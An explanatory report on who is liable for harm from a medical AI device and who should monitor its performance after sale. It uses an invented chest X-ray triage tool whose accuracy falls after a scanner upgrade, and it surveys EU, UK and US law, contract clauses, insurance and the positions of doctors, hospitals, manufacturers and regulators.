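A small hospital may get few of these clauses. How far a performance warranty favours the buyer depends partly on each side's bargaining power, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations*. A hospital that buys one tool for 100 X-rays a day has little bargaining power. At the workshop Evans and colleagues describe, suppliers said they were reluctant to disclose information they considered commercially sensitive, which buyers could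 see as evasive. NHS buyers also altered national forms to suit local concerns but kept the changes to themselves for fear of looking like outliers. As a result, suppliers faced different demands from each customer, and customers could not learn from one another.

Joint buying would help with both problems. Much NHS spending already goes through framework agreements, in which a central host approves suppliers and sets the terms for later purchases. The workshop suggested putting performance measures into these agreements. A framework could state once the audit rule, the notice periods and the right to share results, and each hospital would add only its own scanners and contacts. This would also be easier for a small manufacturer, which could not sensibly run a different schedule for each of 50 hospitals.

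A performance clause only works if someone measures performance. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, 65% used predictive models built into their patient records, and only 44% of those had tested the models for bias on their own patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. A hospital that doesn't count missed collapsed lungs can't show that the tool has reached the limit of 12, however many it misses. Before signing, the invented hospital should therefore name someone to do the audit and set aside working hours for it. If it cannot spare anyone, it can ask a neighbouring hospital or the manufacturer to do the counting and write that into the schedule, but it will still have to supply the radiologists' reports.

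## Who pays when a patient is harmed?

The patient whose collapsed lung went unflagged is not a party to the contract between the hospital and the manufacturer, but can seek compensation in two ways. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the hospital or a clinician fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the injury. A product liability claim requires proof that a defect in the device caused the injury. Under EU law, the manufacturer can then be liable even if it took every care, while many American courts judge claims about a device's design or warnings much as they judge negligence claims.

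### What the hospital knew

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician or hospital would have done. The legal news service Law360 reports the view that an AI case will depend on whether the doctor departed from that standard and caused harm, and that the reason for the departure, such as automation bias, matters less. Lawyers may also cross-examine a doctor about ignored alerts. At the invented hospital, 73% of the flags are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but patients sue over the dismissed flags that were correct.

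The standard of care can also change. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that using AI will become part of reasonable practice, in which case a hospital might have to defend switching a tool off as well as leaving it on.

For now, hospitals are the usual target of claims in the United States. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, the healthcare provider remains liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

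Suppose the invented hospital's audit finds the fall in sensitivity on day 35 and the corrected version arrives on day 150, but the hospital changes nothing in between and unflagged X-rays wait three days. The tool misses about 46 more collapsed lungs in that period, and each of those patients can prove that the hospital knew about the fall. The hospital might reply that every X-ray waited three days before it bought the tool, but this defense is weaker than it sounds because a court would ask what a careful hospital would have done once it had the audit result. Reading the unflagged X-rays the same day would have changed the order of the work much more than the amount.

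A patient harmed before day 35 has to argue that the hospital should have looked sooner. In Britain, the patient's lawyer can support that argument by comparing the hospital's checks with those the Royal College of Radiologists' guide recommends. Not measuring is therefore a poor defence, but an audit that nobody acted on is probably worse evidence against the hospital than no audit at all, which discourages auditing. American law reduces this disincentive a little by keeping out of lawsuits some safety analyses that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation, though it doesn't protect the underlying patient records.

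### What the manufacturer knew

Most copies of the software are identical, so a patient's claim will usually concern the design or the warnings, and rarely a defect in a single copy. In the previous section's example, the manufacturer learns by day 64 that two other hospitals have the same fault. If ten hospitals used that scanner software and the manufacturer waited 90 days to tell them, the tool would miss about 180 collapsed lungs at those hospitals that it would have flagged before the upgrade. The best evidence against the manufacturer would be its own investigation report.

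A manufacturer that warns promptly shifts much of the risk of liability to the hospital. Most American states follow the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. A hospital that received a clear safety notice but never read it would have trouble blaming the device.

### Proving that the fault caused the harm

English and American civil courts generally require the patient to show that the fault more likely than not caused the harm. After the upgrade, the invented tool misses 20 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and it would have missed ten of those without the fault. On these figures alone, the chance that the fault caused any one patient's miss is 50%, which is not enough. All 20 patients could lose their claims against the manufacturer, even though the fault harmed some of them.

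The raw scores could separate the patients missed because of the upgrade from those the tool would have missed anyway. If the upgrade lowered every diseased patient's score by the same 0.44 standard deviations, then without it the tool would have flagged only the patients whose scores now lie within 0.44 standard deviations of the threshold. Ten of the twenty patients could then prove this step. Real scores would not shift so evenly, so they would give each patient only a probability of having been flagged without the upgrade, but that probability would be well above 50% for some.

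A claim against the hospital avoids this problem if the hospital knew about the fall. Same-day reading would have caught all 20, no matter which of them the tool would have missed before the fall.

In either claim, the patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. A small collapsed lung often heals without treatment, but one that builds up pressure in the chest can kill quickly. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an insurance provider for nurses, lists the difficulty of proving negligence and causation, and how attractive the case looks to a lawyer, among the factors that decide whether a patient gets any redress. A patient who recovered after three worrying days will seldom find a lawyer to take the case.

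### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, which settles an old dispute over whether a program without a physical form was a product. If the hypothetical hospital bought its tool before 9 December 2026, the old rules still apply. A later update can bring the tool under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, because the modified version then counts as newly supplied.

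Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. The German government, for example, proposed a replacement for its Product Liability Act in late 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will mostly have to keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the measures each country has notified, so a hospital can check its own country's.

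Four changes matter most for a device whose performance falls after sale.

**Control through updates.** Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The invented manufacturer could have used this defence, since its tool worked well until the hospital changed the scanner. The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company.

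The patient still has to establish a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of other products that the manufacturer could foresee being used with its own, and a scanner upgrade is easy to foresee. The manufacturer's best argument would be that its instructions disclosed a 10% miss rate. That would probably answer a claim over an ordinary miss, but not one over an unexplained fall in sensitivity to 80%. A 2015 ruling on pacemakers by the EU's Court of Justice also helps patients, because it means a potential defect found in a group of identical devices can make every device in the group defective.

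A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the chest X-ray model by itself would risk this liability. It could not count on being exempt as a public body that makes no sales. In 2001 the Court of Justice applied the old directive to a Danish public hospital authority after a fluid from its own hospital pharmacy ruined a donor kidney.

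**Disclosure of evidence.** Once a patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For the invented tool, this would mean the scores, the release history and the results from other hospitals. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. These rules could help some of the patients stuck at 50%, although national courts may interpret "likely" differently.

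A manufacturer cannot limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. If the hospital's carelessness also contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount and can only try to recover part of it from the hospital afterwards.

None of this makes it easier to sue a hospital that only used the device. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims that a hospital monitored a device carelessly therefore depend on national law, which can be more generous to patients. French courts hold public hospitals liable without fault when equipment they use fails. The Court of Justice accepted in 2011 that they may do so, in a case about a patient burned by a heated mattress.

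Where national law offers no such help, a patient in the EU will soon find it easier to build a case against the manufacturer than against the hospital, even when only the hospital could have noticed the fault.

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old model, and it is unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of the Act in 2025.

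### American pre-emption

In the United States, whether a patient can claim damages from the manufacturer depends on how the device reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Damages awarded under state law can count as such a requirement, in which case federal law overrides, or pre-empts, the claim.

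In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's claims against Medtronic proceed after her pacemaker lead failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the lead as equivalent to an existing device, and the Court reasoned that this kind of clearance sets no safety requirements specific to the new device. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a clearance, compared with about 1,200 on a full premarket approval.

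*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. Because the catheter had full premarket approval, the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the family's claims over its design and labelling. A patient can still sue over such a device by showing that the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

Almost all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, as the invented tool very likely would, so the *Lohr* rule leaves most manufacturers open to state-law claims. The rest came through full approval or the De Novo route, and courts have not settled whether De Novo authorisation blocks such claims.

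### The cases so far

Few courts have decided who is liable when an AI medical device harms a patient. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court considered a wrongful-death claim over an algorithm that screens for heart abnormalities (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

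Here the licence did affect the claim of a patient who had not signed it, because it helped define whose job the diagnosis was. It did not waive anyone's rights. Manufacturers will want similar wording in their contracts. That wording fits the hypothetical tool less well, because a doctor cannot make a final decision about an X-ray that is still in the queue.

Two patients in Texas who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued, alleging that the TruDi navigation system misled their surgeons, according to the Reuters investigation that counted adverse event reports. The maker had added AI to the system. The company that now owns TruDi says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries, and the dispute is pending. Claims like these begin with a visible event in an operating theatre, which is absent when a flag is missed.

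Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI litigation in general, but the Alabama decision went the other way, and there are too few medical cases to show a trend.

### Indemnities, caps and insurance

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other, often to a year's fees. Both affect how the hospital and the manufacturer divide the cost after a patient wins a judgment.

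Suppose a hospital pays €50,000 a year for an AI tool. A court awards a harmed patient €1 million and finds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. Each is liable to the patient for the whole sum, and the patient collects it from the hospital.

| Contract between hospital and manufacturer | Patient receives | Hospital ends up paying | Manufacturer ends up paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
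| No clause on the matter | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Manufacturer indemnifies the hospital for any claim involving a device fault | €1,000,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| Same indemnity, but everything the manufacturer owes the hospital is capped at one year's fees | €1,000,000 | €950,000 | €50,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the manufacturer for all claims from clinical use | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |

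The third contract costs the hospital €550,000 more than having no clause, even though it contains an indemnity. A hospital that negotiates an indemnity needs to check that the cap does not apply to the indemnity.

The cap also applies in only one direction. If the patient had collected from the manufacturer, the manufacturer would have paid the full €1 million and could have recovered at most €400,000 from the hospital.

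English law also protects the victim's claim while letting companies agree who bears the cost. Since 1977, businesses have not been able to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the driver of a hired excavator negligently killed a man, and the hire contract passed the cost from the machine's owner to the company hiring it. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause because it did not affect the widow's right to compensation.

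Insurance determines whether the money is available. If the hospital's policy leaves it to pay the first €100,000 of a claim, then under the capped contract it pays that amount and its insurer pays €850,000, provided the policy covers the event. *AI in healthcare*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists insurers' silence on AI among the unresolved problems in Britain, so a hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a missed flag.

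A manufacturer's insurance policy can also fall short because one faulty release can harm patients at every customer at once. Suppose the policy pays at most €3 million a year in total, and ten of the manufacturer's 50 hospitals each face a €400,000 award from the same fault. The awards total €4 million, so if the company has no other money, its indemnities fall €1 million short and the hospitals bear that loss.

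NSO advises buyers to negotiate for both an indemnity and adequate developer insurance, and to make sure the disclaimers in the vendor's terms of use don't apply. It says this is currently a buyer's market, though a small hospital negotiating alone may not have that advantage.

*AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, recommends that indemnities expressly cover claims of algorithmic bias. It predicts that vendors will resist making broad promises, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for others.

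### The doctors' case

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest group representing US doctors, wants the law to settle more of how responsibility is divided. In October 2026 it announced a liability framework for clinical AI. The framework gives doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA thinks doctors should not have to stand between the AI and the patient when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. According to Tanner, its guiding principle is that the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm should be accountable.

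Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. A doctors' group would object to such a clause because it leaves a practice or hospital paying for a design fault that only the vendor could have prevented, as the last row of the table shows. A small practice may also have had no chance to negotiate the clause.

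In November the AMA called for federal and state laws that protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Where an organisation requires the use of a particular product, hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors.

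The invented tool illustrates the AMA's concern. The radiologist did not choose it, cannot see the scores, and may not know that an X-ray is waiting because the tool failed to flag it. Blaming that radiologist for a three-day delay would be unfair and would not fix the model.

However, the proposal could leave a seriously injured patient with nobody to sue unless the hospital had been careless. The shield would protect the doctor, and if the device had full premarket approval, *Riegel* would block most claims against the manufacturer. A licence like the one in Alabama might protect a developer too. The insurance requirement does not solve this, since an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. A fairer version would shield doctors only where the patient keeps a workable claim against somebody else.

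### The "liability sink" in Britain

British doctors similarly fear becoming a "liability sink", meaning that the clinician who had the last contact with the patient absorbs the blame for a fault in the system. Medical Protection, which provides indemnity and legal support to doctors, welcomed the National Commission's recognition of this risk in September 2026. It agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, and argued that responsibility belongs with those best able to control them. It was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law.

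An NHS hospital normally answers for its staff's negligence and pays the damages, so the risks to a doctor it employs are mostly non-financial, such as a complaint to the professional regulator or being named at an inquest. Medical Protection also has an interest in how responsibility is divided, since a larger share for manufacturers would mean fewer claims for organisations that indemnify doctors.

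Dissatisfaction with the current law extends well beyond doctors. Browne Jacobson reports that 761 people and organisations answered the Commission's call for evidence, and that 77% to 88% of each group of respondents considered the legal framework insufficient or full of significant gaps. People who answer such calls tend to have a grievance, but agreement among patients, clinicians and industry is harder to dismiss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has been preparing a statement on liability for AI harms. It has already confirmed that an AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient will always have to sue a person or an organisation.

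### How hospitals and manufacturers reply

Hospitals broadly agree with the doctors that developers should bear more of the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are opaque, which makes flaws hard to identify. Hospitals have less reason to like the AMA's rule on required use. At the invented hospital, every chest X-ray goes through the tool by default, so the rule would make the hospital one of the liable parties.

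Device makers object more to new duties than to liability. AdvaMed, their American trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid post-market monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. A manufacturer could also reasonably argue that it cannot cheaply insure against scanner upgrades that nobody tells it about.

The sharpest disagreement concerns AI agents, which act with less supervision than a tool that sorts X-rays. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. He told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. He saw this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept a share of the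 risk.

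## Who should carry more of the monitoring?

The parties that disagree about compensation for harm also disagree about who should do the routine checking that could prevent it. They have set out their positions in two American consultations and before a British commission.

In 2025 the FDA asked how to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices and received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and doctors wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, manufacturers opposed a universal requirement, and patients wanted stronger reporting. A 2026 consultation on generative AI in medical devices drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups again asked the FDA to make technology companies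 responsible for a tool's safety and performance, arguing that its makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

### Hospitals and surgeons

The American Hospital Association, the main lobby for US hospitals, accepts that someone has to measure AI tools after deployment because of bias, drift and "hallucinations" (output that a model makes up), but it thinks manufacturers should do it. Ashley Thompson, a senior vice president at the association, told the FDA that the "black box" nature of many systems makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws that affect accuracy. She added that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, may not have the staff for AI governance and continuing checks. She therefore asked for "post-market measurement and evaluation standards" for vendors.

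The AHA would scale monitoring to risk, with some manufacturers retesting their devices periodically and others watching them continuously. It also wants adverse event reports to cover risks specific to AI. It would have the FDA concentrate on tools that diagnose or treat disease and leave aside administrative software and clinical decision support. Taken literally, the exemption for clinical decision support could cover tools like the sepsis alert that Michigan had to pause, one of the better-documented failures. The American College of Surgeons also supports monitoring by vendors rather than by surgeons or other clinicians.

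Opacity is a good reason to make the manufacturer responsible for investigating failures but a weak reason to make it responsible for detecting them, so it supports less than the AHA suggests. The invented hospital found that its tool had missed 14 of 70 collapsed lungs without knowing anything about the model, but it needed the manufacturer to find out why.

The argument from size is stronger, because small hospitals see few cases and hiring more people would not change that. A rural hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day, a fifth of the invented hospital's number, would see 0.4 collapsed lungs a day and need 175 days to collect 70 cases. Five such hospitals using the same tool and scanner software could together collect 70 cases in 35 days. By then, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have caused about seven extra misses across all five hospitals, compared with seven at each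 if they audited separately. Someone would need access to the results from all five, and the manufacturer is an obvious candidate.

Even if manufacturers had a duty to monitor their devices, someone at each rural hospital would still have to send them the radiologists' reports and the date of every scanner upgrade.

### How much monitoring can hospitals manage?

The 2023 survey that found limited testing for bias in American hospitals gives the AHA's position some support. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on local patients. Hospitals with higher operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to have done so. But the survey relied on self-reports, and a single test before launch could count. The models it covered were in patient-record systems and are often not medical devices, so it is only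 indirect evidence about imaging tools.

Conteh and colleagues likewise name unequal capacity for governance as one of the four main gaps in American oversight. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 radiology survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

For one tool, the work is modest. Suppose that each day at the invented hospital, an auditor spends one minute on each of three reports that software marks as showing a collapsed lung, and a radiologist spends two minutes on each of five X-rays on which the tool and the report disagree. That is 13 minutes a day, or just under eight hours for a 35-day audit. Four audits a year would take about 30 hours. At €100 an hour, they would cost about €3,000, or 6% of the €50,000 yearly fee assumed in the insurance example.

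The load grows with the number of tools. The Mayo Clinic monitors 17, which at this rate would take more than 500 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job, not counting time spent investigating alarms. A manufacturer with 50 customers could run 200 audits of its own tool in about 1,500 hours, roughly one employee's working year, and would develop the method only once. Workload is a better argument for central monitoring than opacity.

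### Radiologists who want to keep a share

The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed generally thought that vendors and healthcare providers should share the monitoring. Several leaned towards giving providers most of it, because providers owe the primary duty of care to the patient. One said that hospitals could not leave it to vendors "to mark their own homework".

The researchers approached 36 practising radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and interviewed the 16 who agreed, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation, so many answers describe how they had first evaluated a tool. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company during the study and already knew nine of the participants professionally. The study is therefore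 good evidence about obstacles but weak evidence about how many radiologists hold each view.

Participants complained most often about lack of time. One had done the monitoring unpaid and without having the hours recognised. Another said of a vendor, "We were offered no monitoring suggestions". Others described privacy rules that stopped a hospital from sharing data with the vendor, and one did not know what should count as an adverse event for an AI tool or how to report one. So the people who want hospitals to keep much of the work also describe hospitals that are poorly equipped for it.

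The objection that manufacturers would be marking their own homework applies even if they are honest. A bad result can oblige a manufacturer to report to a regulator, correct the product and warn its customers, yet the manufacturer chooses the statistical method. A manufacturer that pools results from 50 hospitals can truthfully publish a sensitivity of 89.8% while sensitivity at one of them is 80%.

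But a hospital that monitors an AI tool is also judging its own decisions and work. It chose the tool and may have cut jobs because of it, and its audit could later be used as evidence against it in court. It also checks the tool against reports written by its own radiologists. A sensible safeguard is for the hospital to count the misses and send the manufacturer the cases behind the count, so that each can challenge the other.

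Some participants wanted a level of responsibility between the single hospital and the manufacturer. One British radiologist wanted the regional imaging networks, in which NHS hospitals share imaging work, to handle AI governance so that individual trusts were not overstretched. Another warned that regional directives may not match what is useful locally. Networks would suit the audit because they can combine cases from small hospitals. The department itself has to respond to an alarm, since only it can decide to read its unflagged X-rays sooner.

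### Manufacturers

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, told the FDA that existing quality system rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking a design and following a device after sale. It did not argue that monitoring is unnecessary, but said that duplicate or overly prescriptive requirements could harm both safety and innovation. It prefers requirements based on risk and international standards, because "there is no one-size-fits all approach to performance monitoring". Olympus also wanted to rely on existing quality systems, and Masimo supported a risk-based approach.

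A uniform monitoring rule could fail for rare diseases. Suppose the FDA required every manufacturer to report results on 200 confirmed cases from each hospital. The hypothetical hospital, which does 100 scans a day, would collect 200 cases of collapsed lung in 100 days, but would need about 55 years for a condition that appears on one scan in 10,000. The monitoring method therefore has to fit the device.

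The AHA and AdvaMed both want duties to vary with risk, but they disagree about the starting point. The AHA wants the FDA to add monitoring requirements and then adjust them, while AdvaMed wants the present rules to remain the norm. On this point the evidence favours the hospitals, because the American quality rules rely on complaints, and people can't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

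Mark Leahey, chief executive of the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), another trade group, wrote that models that update themselves may need special monitoring. He said locked models, which do not change on their own, may carry lower risk and may not need post-market monitoring.

A locked model cannot learn something wrong from new data, but the best-documented failures in imaging, including those of the Scottish and Swiss mammography tools, involved models that had not changed. A rule that exempted locked models would also exempt the invented tool.

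Risk also depends on the hospital, since a missed flag does more harm in a department with a long queue. A regulator that sorts devices into risk classes treats departments with long and short queues the same. If duties are to match risk, the manufacturer's share can depend on the product, but the hospital's share should depend on how it uses the product.

British industry has asked for more detail than its American counterpart. The trade association techUK called on the MHRA to define its expectations for post-market surveillance of AI tools that change over time, including drift monitoring, improper use and the triggers for escalating a problem. Clear expectations let a company budget for surveillance and prevent competitors from undercutting it by doing less.

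### Patients

Patients who wrote to the FDA wanted results they can see and measures that reflect how faults affect them. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed extra visits, extra tests, confusion about a changed care plan and distress, and wrote that ordinary performance figures rarely record such burdens. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, asked for disclosure when AI plays a part in a decision, notice when a model changes, and testing across diverse populations.

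Downing's point matters more for some tools than others. A false flag from the invented tool moves an X-ray up a list, and the patient will probably never know. A false flag in breast screening can bring a healthy woman back to hospital. At its preset threshold, the Scottish tool would have recalled about nine times as many women as the first human reader. Needless recalls matter as much to those women as the tool's high sensitivity. Only hospitals hold records of extra appointments, so even patients who want more from manufacturers are asking for data that hospitals would have to collect.

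Publishing every hospital's results would also create false alarms. If 50 hospitals audited a sound tool each quarter and used the limit of 12 misses in 70, about two would exceed it by chance each time. Local newspapers could then report that a hospital's tool was dangerous when nothing was wrong with it. Publishing each result with its margin of error, next to results from earlier quarters, would reduce this problem.

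### Britain's National Commission

In Britain, the debate has moved from consultation towards policy. The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025, and its call for evidence ran for about six weeks, until 2 February 2026. The MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses, of which 511 came from individuals, 238 from organisations and 12 from respondents who did not specify. Most individuals were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals.

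In each main group, including industry, between 61% and 68% of respondents disagreed that the current framework for post-market surveillance is sufficient. Industry respondents were the most likely to call it sufficient, at 23%. The groups differed more sharply over regulation in general. Among patients and members of the public, 77% thought the overall framework was too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it was too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare providers were divided, with 48% calling it restrictive and 38% loose.

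Respondents broadly agreed that no single person or institution should carry the whole responsibility. One public body proposed that manufacturers design transparent and robust systems, providers ensure safe deployment and governance, and clinicians remain accountable for their judgement. This leaves unclear who measures the tool's sensitivity a year after installation, since the task could fall under the manufacturer's duty to make the system "robust" or the hospital's duty of "governance". Many calls for shared responsibility also fail to name such tasks, so each party can reasonably assume that the other is doing them.

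According to HTN, the Commission's report of 10 September 2026 sets out a "shared-responsibility model" with distinct duties for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other parts of the system. The Commission wants contracts to record what manufacturers and providers commit to. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for telling the regulator about degradation and emerging risks. Those that broke the law could face financial penalties. The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme. Some professionals who answered the call for evidence had not known that the scheme covers devices.

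The Commission proposes an AI readiness toolbox for hospitals, which the health departments would develop. Hospitals would use it to work out whether they are ready for a particular product, which controls they need and who would be in charge. They would share their methods and in return gain access to a collection of other hospitals' practices. With a similar NHS readiness checklist, which is still open for comment, staff identify the harms that a specific tool could cause, list the controls they already have and fill the gaps.

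Under this model, a manufacturer that ignores its duties could be fined, while a hospital that ignores the toolbox would apparently face no penalty and only be less ready. This is defensible, since a fine on a public hospital takes money from patient care. But the hospital is often the only party that can notice a local fault, so the step that everything else depends on would carry the weakest obligation. The Commission offers hospitals one incentive by suggesting that those able to show sufficient readiness could use promising products before full authorisation, which would benefit well-staffed hospitals most.

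The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out initial next steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The step most relevant to monitoring is the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA tries out regulatory methods with developers and healthcare partners. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that this phase will test ways of monitoring AI devices after deployment and that the results will feed into guidance. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation next year on how to classify them. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a roadmap for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

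Accepting the recommendations does not by itself change the law, and a hospital that buys a tool this winter gets no new duties or help from them. For small hospitals, much will depend on whether the roadmap includes money for staff.

### Does responsibility follow control?

One industry organisation told the Commission that parties should share responsibility according to "who controls what across the AI lifecycle". This principle is attractive because it gives each duty to someone who can carry it out, and it settles many cases easily. For example, the manufacturer should test each release because it controls the model and its releases, while the hospital controls the reading order and should make sure that unflagged X-rays do not wait for days.

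The principle is harder to apply when a manufacturer lets hospitals change a setting. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented tool lets them adjust the threshold within a stated range. Staff are tired of false flags, so the hospital raises the threshold, which cuts false flags from 4.9 to about two a day. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, this also lowers sensitivity from 90% to about 81%. The hospital then upgrades its scanner.

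| Missed collapsed lungs per year | Before the scanner upgrade | After the scanner upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold as supplied | 73 (sensitivity 90%) | 146 (80%) |
| Higher threshold, chosen by the hospital | 140 (81%) | 243 (67%) |

Together the two changes add 170 missed cases a year. The upgrade alone would add 73 and the higher threshold alone 67. The remaining 30 occur only because the hospital made both changes, so they cannot be assigned to either one.

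The hospital bought the upgrade and moved the threshold, but the manufacturer decided how far customers could move it and holds the test results that show how sensitivity changes across that range. If the manufacturer did not share those results, the hospital chose its threshold without knowing how sensitivity would change. Instead of holding the hospital responsible for all 170, a fairer division would require the manufacturer to publish the expected sensitivity and specificity across the whole range it allows, and the hospital to audit the tool at the threshold it chooses.

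The same problem arose in real use with Epic's sepsis model, where Epic and the hospital each controlled part of the decision about the alert score. The right score differed so much between Michigan and Emory that Epic could not have picked one value for both, and a hospital could not have found its own value without testing.

Sometimes neither the hospital nor the AI manufacturer controls a change that affects the tool. In Scotland, the company that makes the mammography machines wrote the software upgrade that changed the images. The screening service could at most decide when to install it, and the AI manufacturer had no part in it. A platform company may also control which images reach the tool. Under the control principle, these companies would have duties too, at least to give advance notice of any change that alters images or routing. Proposals that divide the work between a hospital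 and "the vendor" tend to leave them out.

Design choices can also determine who has control. The manufacturer decides whether its software shows the hospital a score or only a flag, and with scores the invented hospital could detect its fault in less than half the time. If duties followed control, a manufacturer that hid the scores would at least have to monitor them itself, and a hospital that refused to share its reports would have to do its own audits. Both sides would then have a reason to share their data. If a regulator instead put all the duties on the hospital because the hospital "controls deployment", the manufacturer would have nothing to gain from sharing.

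### Third parties that pool results

An outside body could combine results from many hospitals and would have no product to defend. Such bodies already exist, both as networks that collect reports of problems and as registries that collect routine data.

ECRI, a device safety nonprofit, announced in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA, according to Health Data Management. Public money pays for that work under a contract. ECRI also runs a network through which hospitals and their staff report device faults, and much of its other income comes from hospitals that subscribe to its services. It has long refused funding from device makers, so it answers the objection about monitors checking their own work better than any in-house team can.

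Such a network can connect problems that affect several manufacturers. If one scanner upgrade harmed the AI tools of four companies, each company might receive a single puzzling complaint, while ECRI would receive four complaints about the same scanner. But the network receives reports only of problems that someone has noticed, and the invented hospital had nothing to report in the 35 days before its audit. The network is therefore most useful once hospitals audit their tools.

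Registries could catch quieter faults because they do not wait for a complaint. The Royal College of Radiologists' registry lacked performance data in 2025 and can do little more than tell a worried department whom to contact. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI is meant to collect such data. However, the American College generally charges practices a yearly fee to join its registries, and each site also pays to connect its systems. Hospitals without staff or money, the ones the AHA is worried about, are therefore the least likely to take part. If the hypothetical fault affected a scanner found mainly in rural hospitals, the registry might contain no images from that scanner.

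A registry can be useful without images. The invented hospital could send the tool's version, the threshold, the scanner model and software version, and the numbers of confirmed and missed collapsed lungs. With this data from each hospital, an analyst could group hospitals by scanner software and find the fault that the five rural hospitals could not find separately. Respondents to the call for evidence did not want surveillance to give manufacturers inappropriate access to patients' data, and leaving out images would ease that worry.

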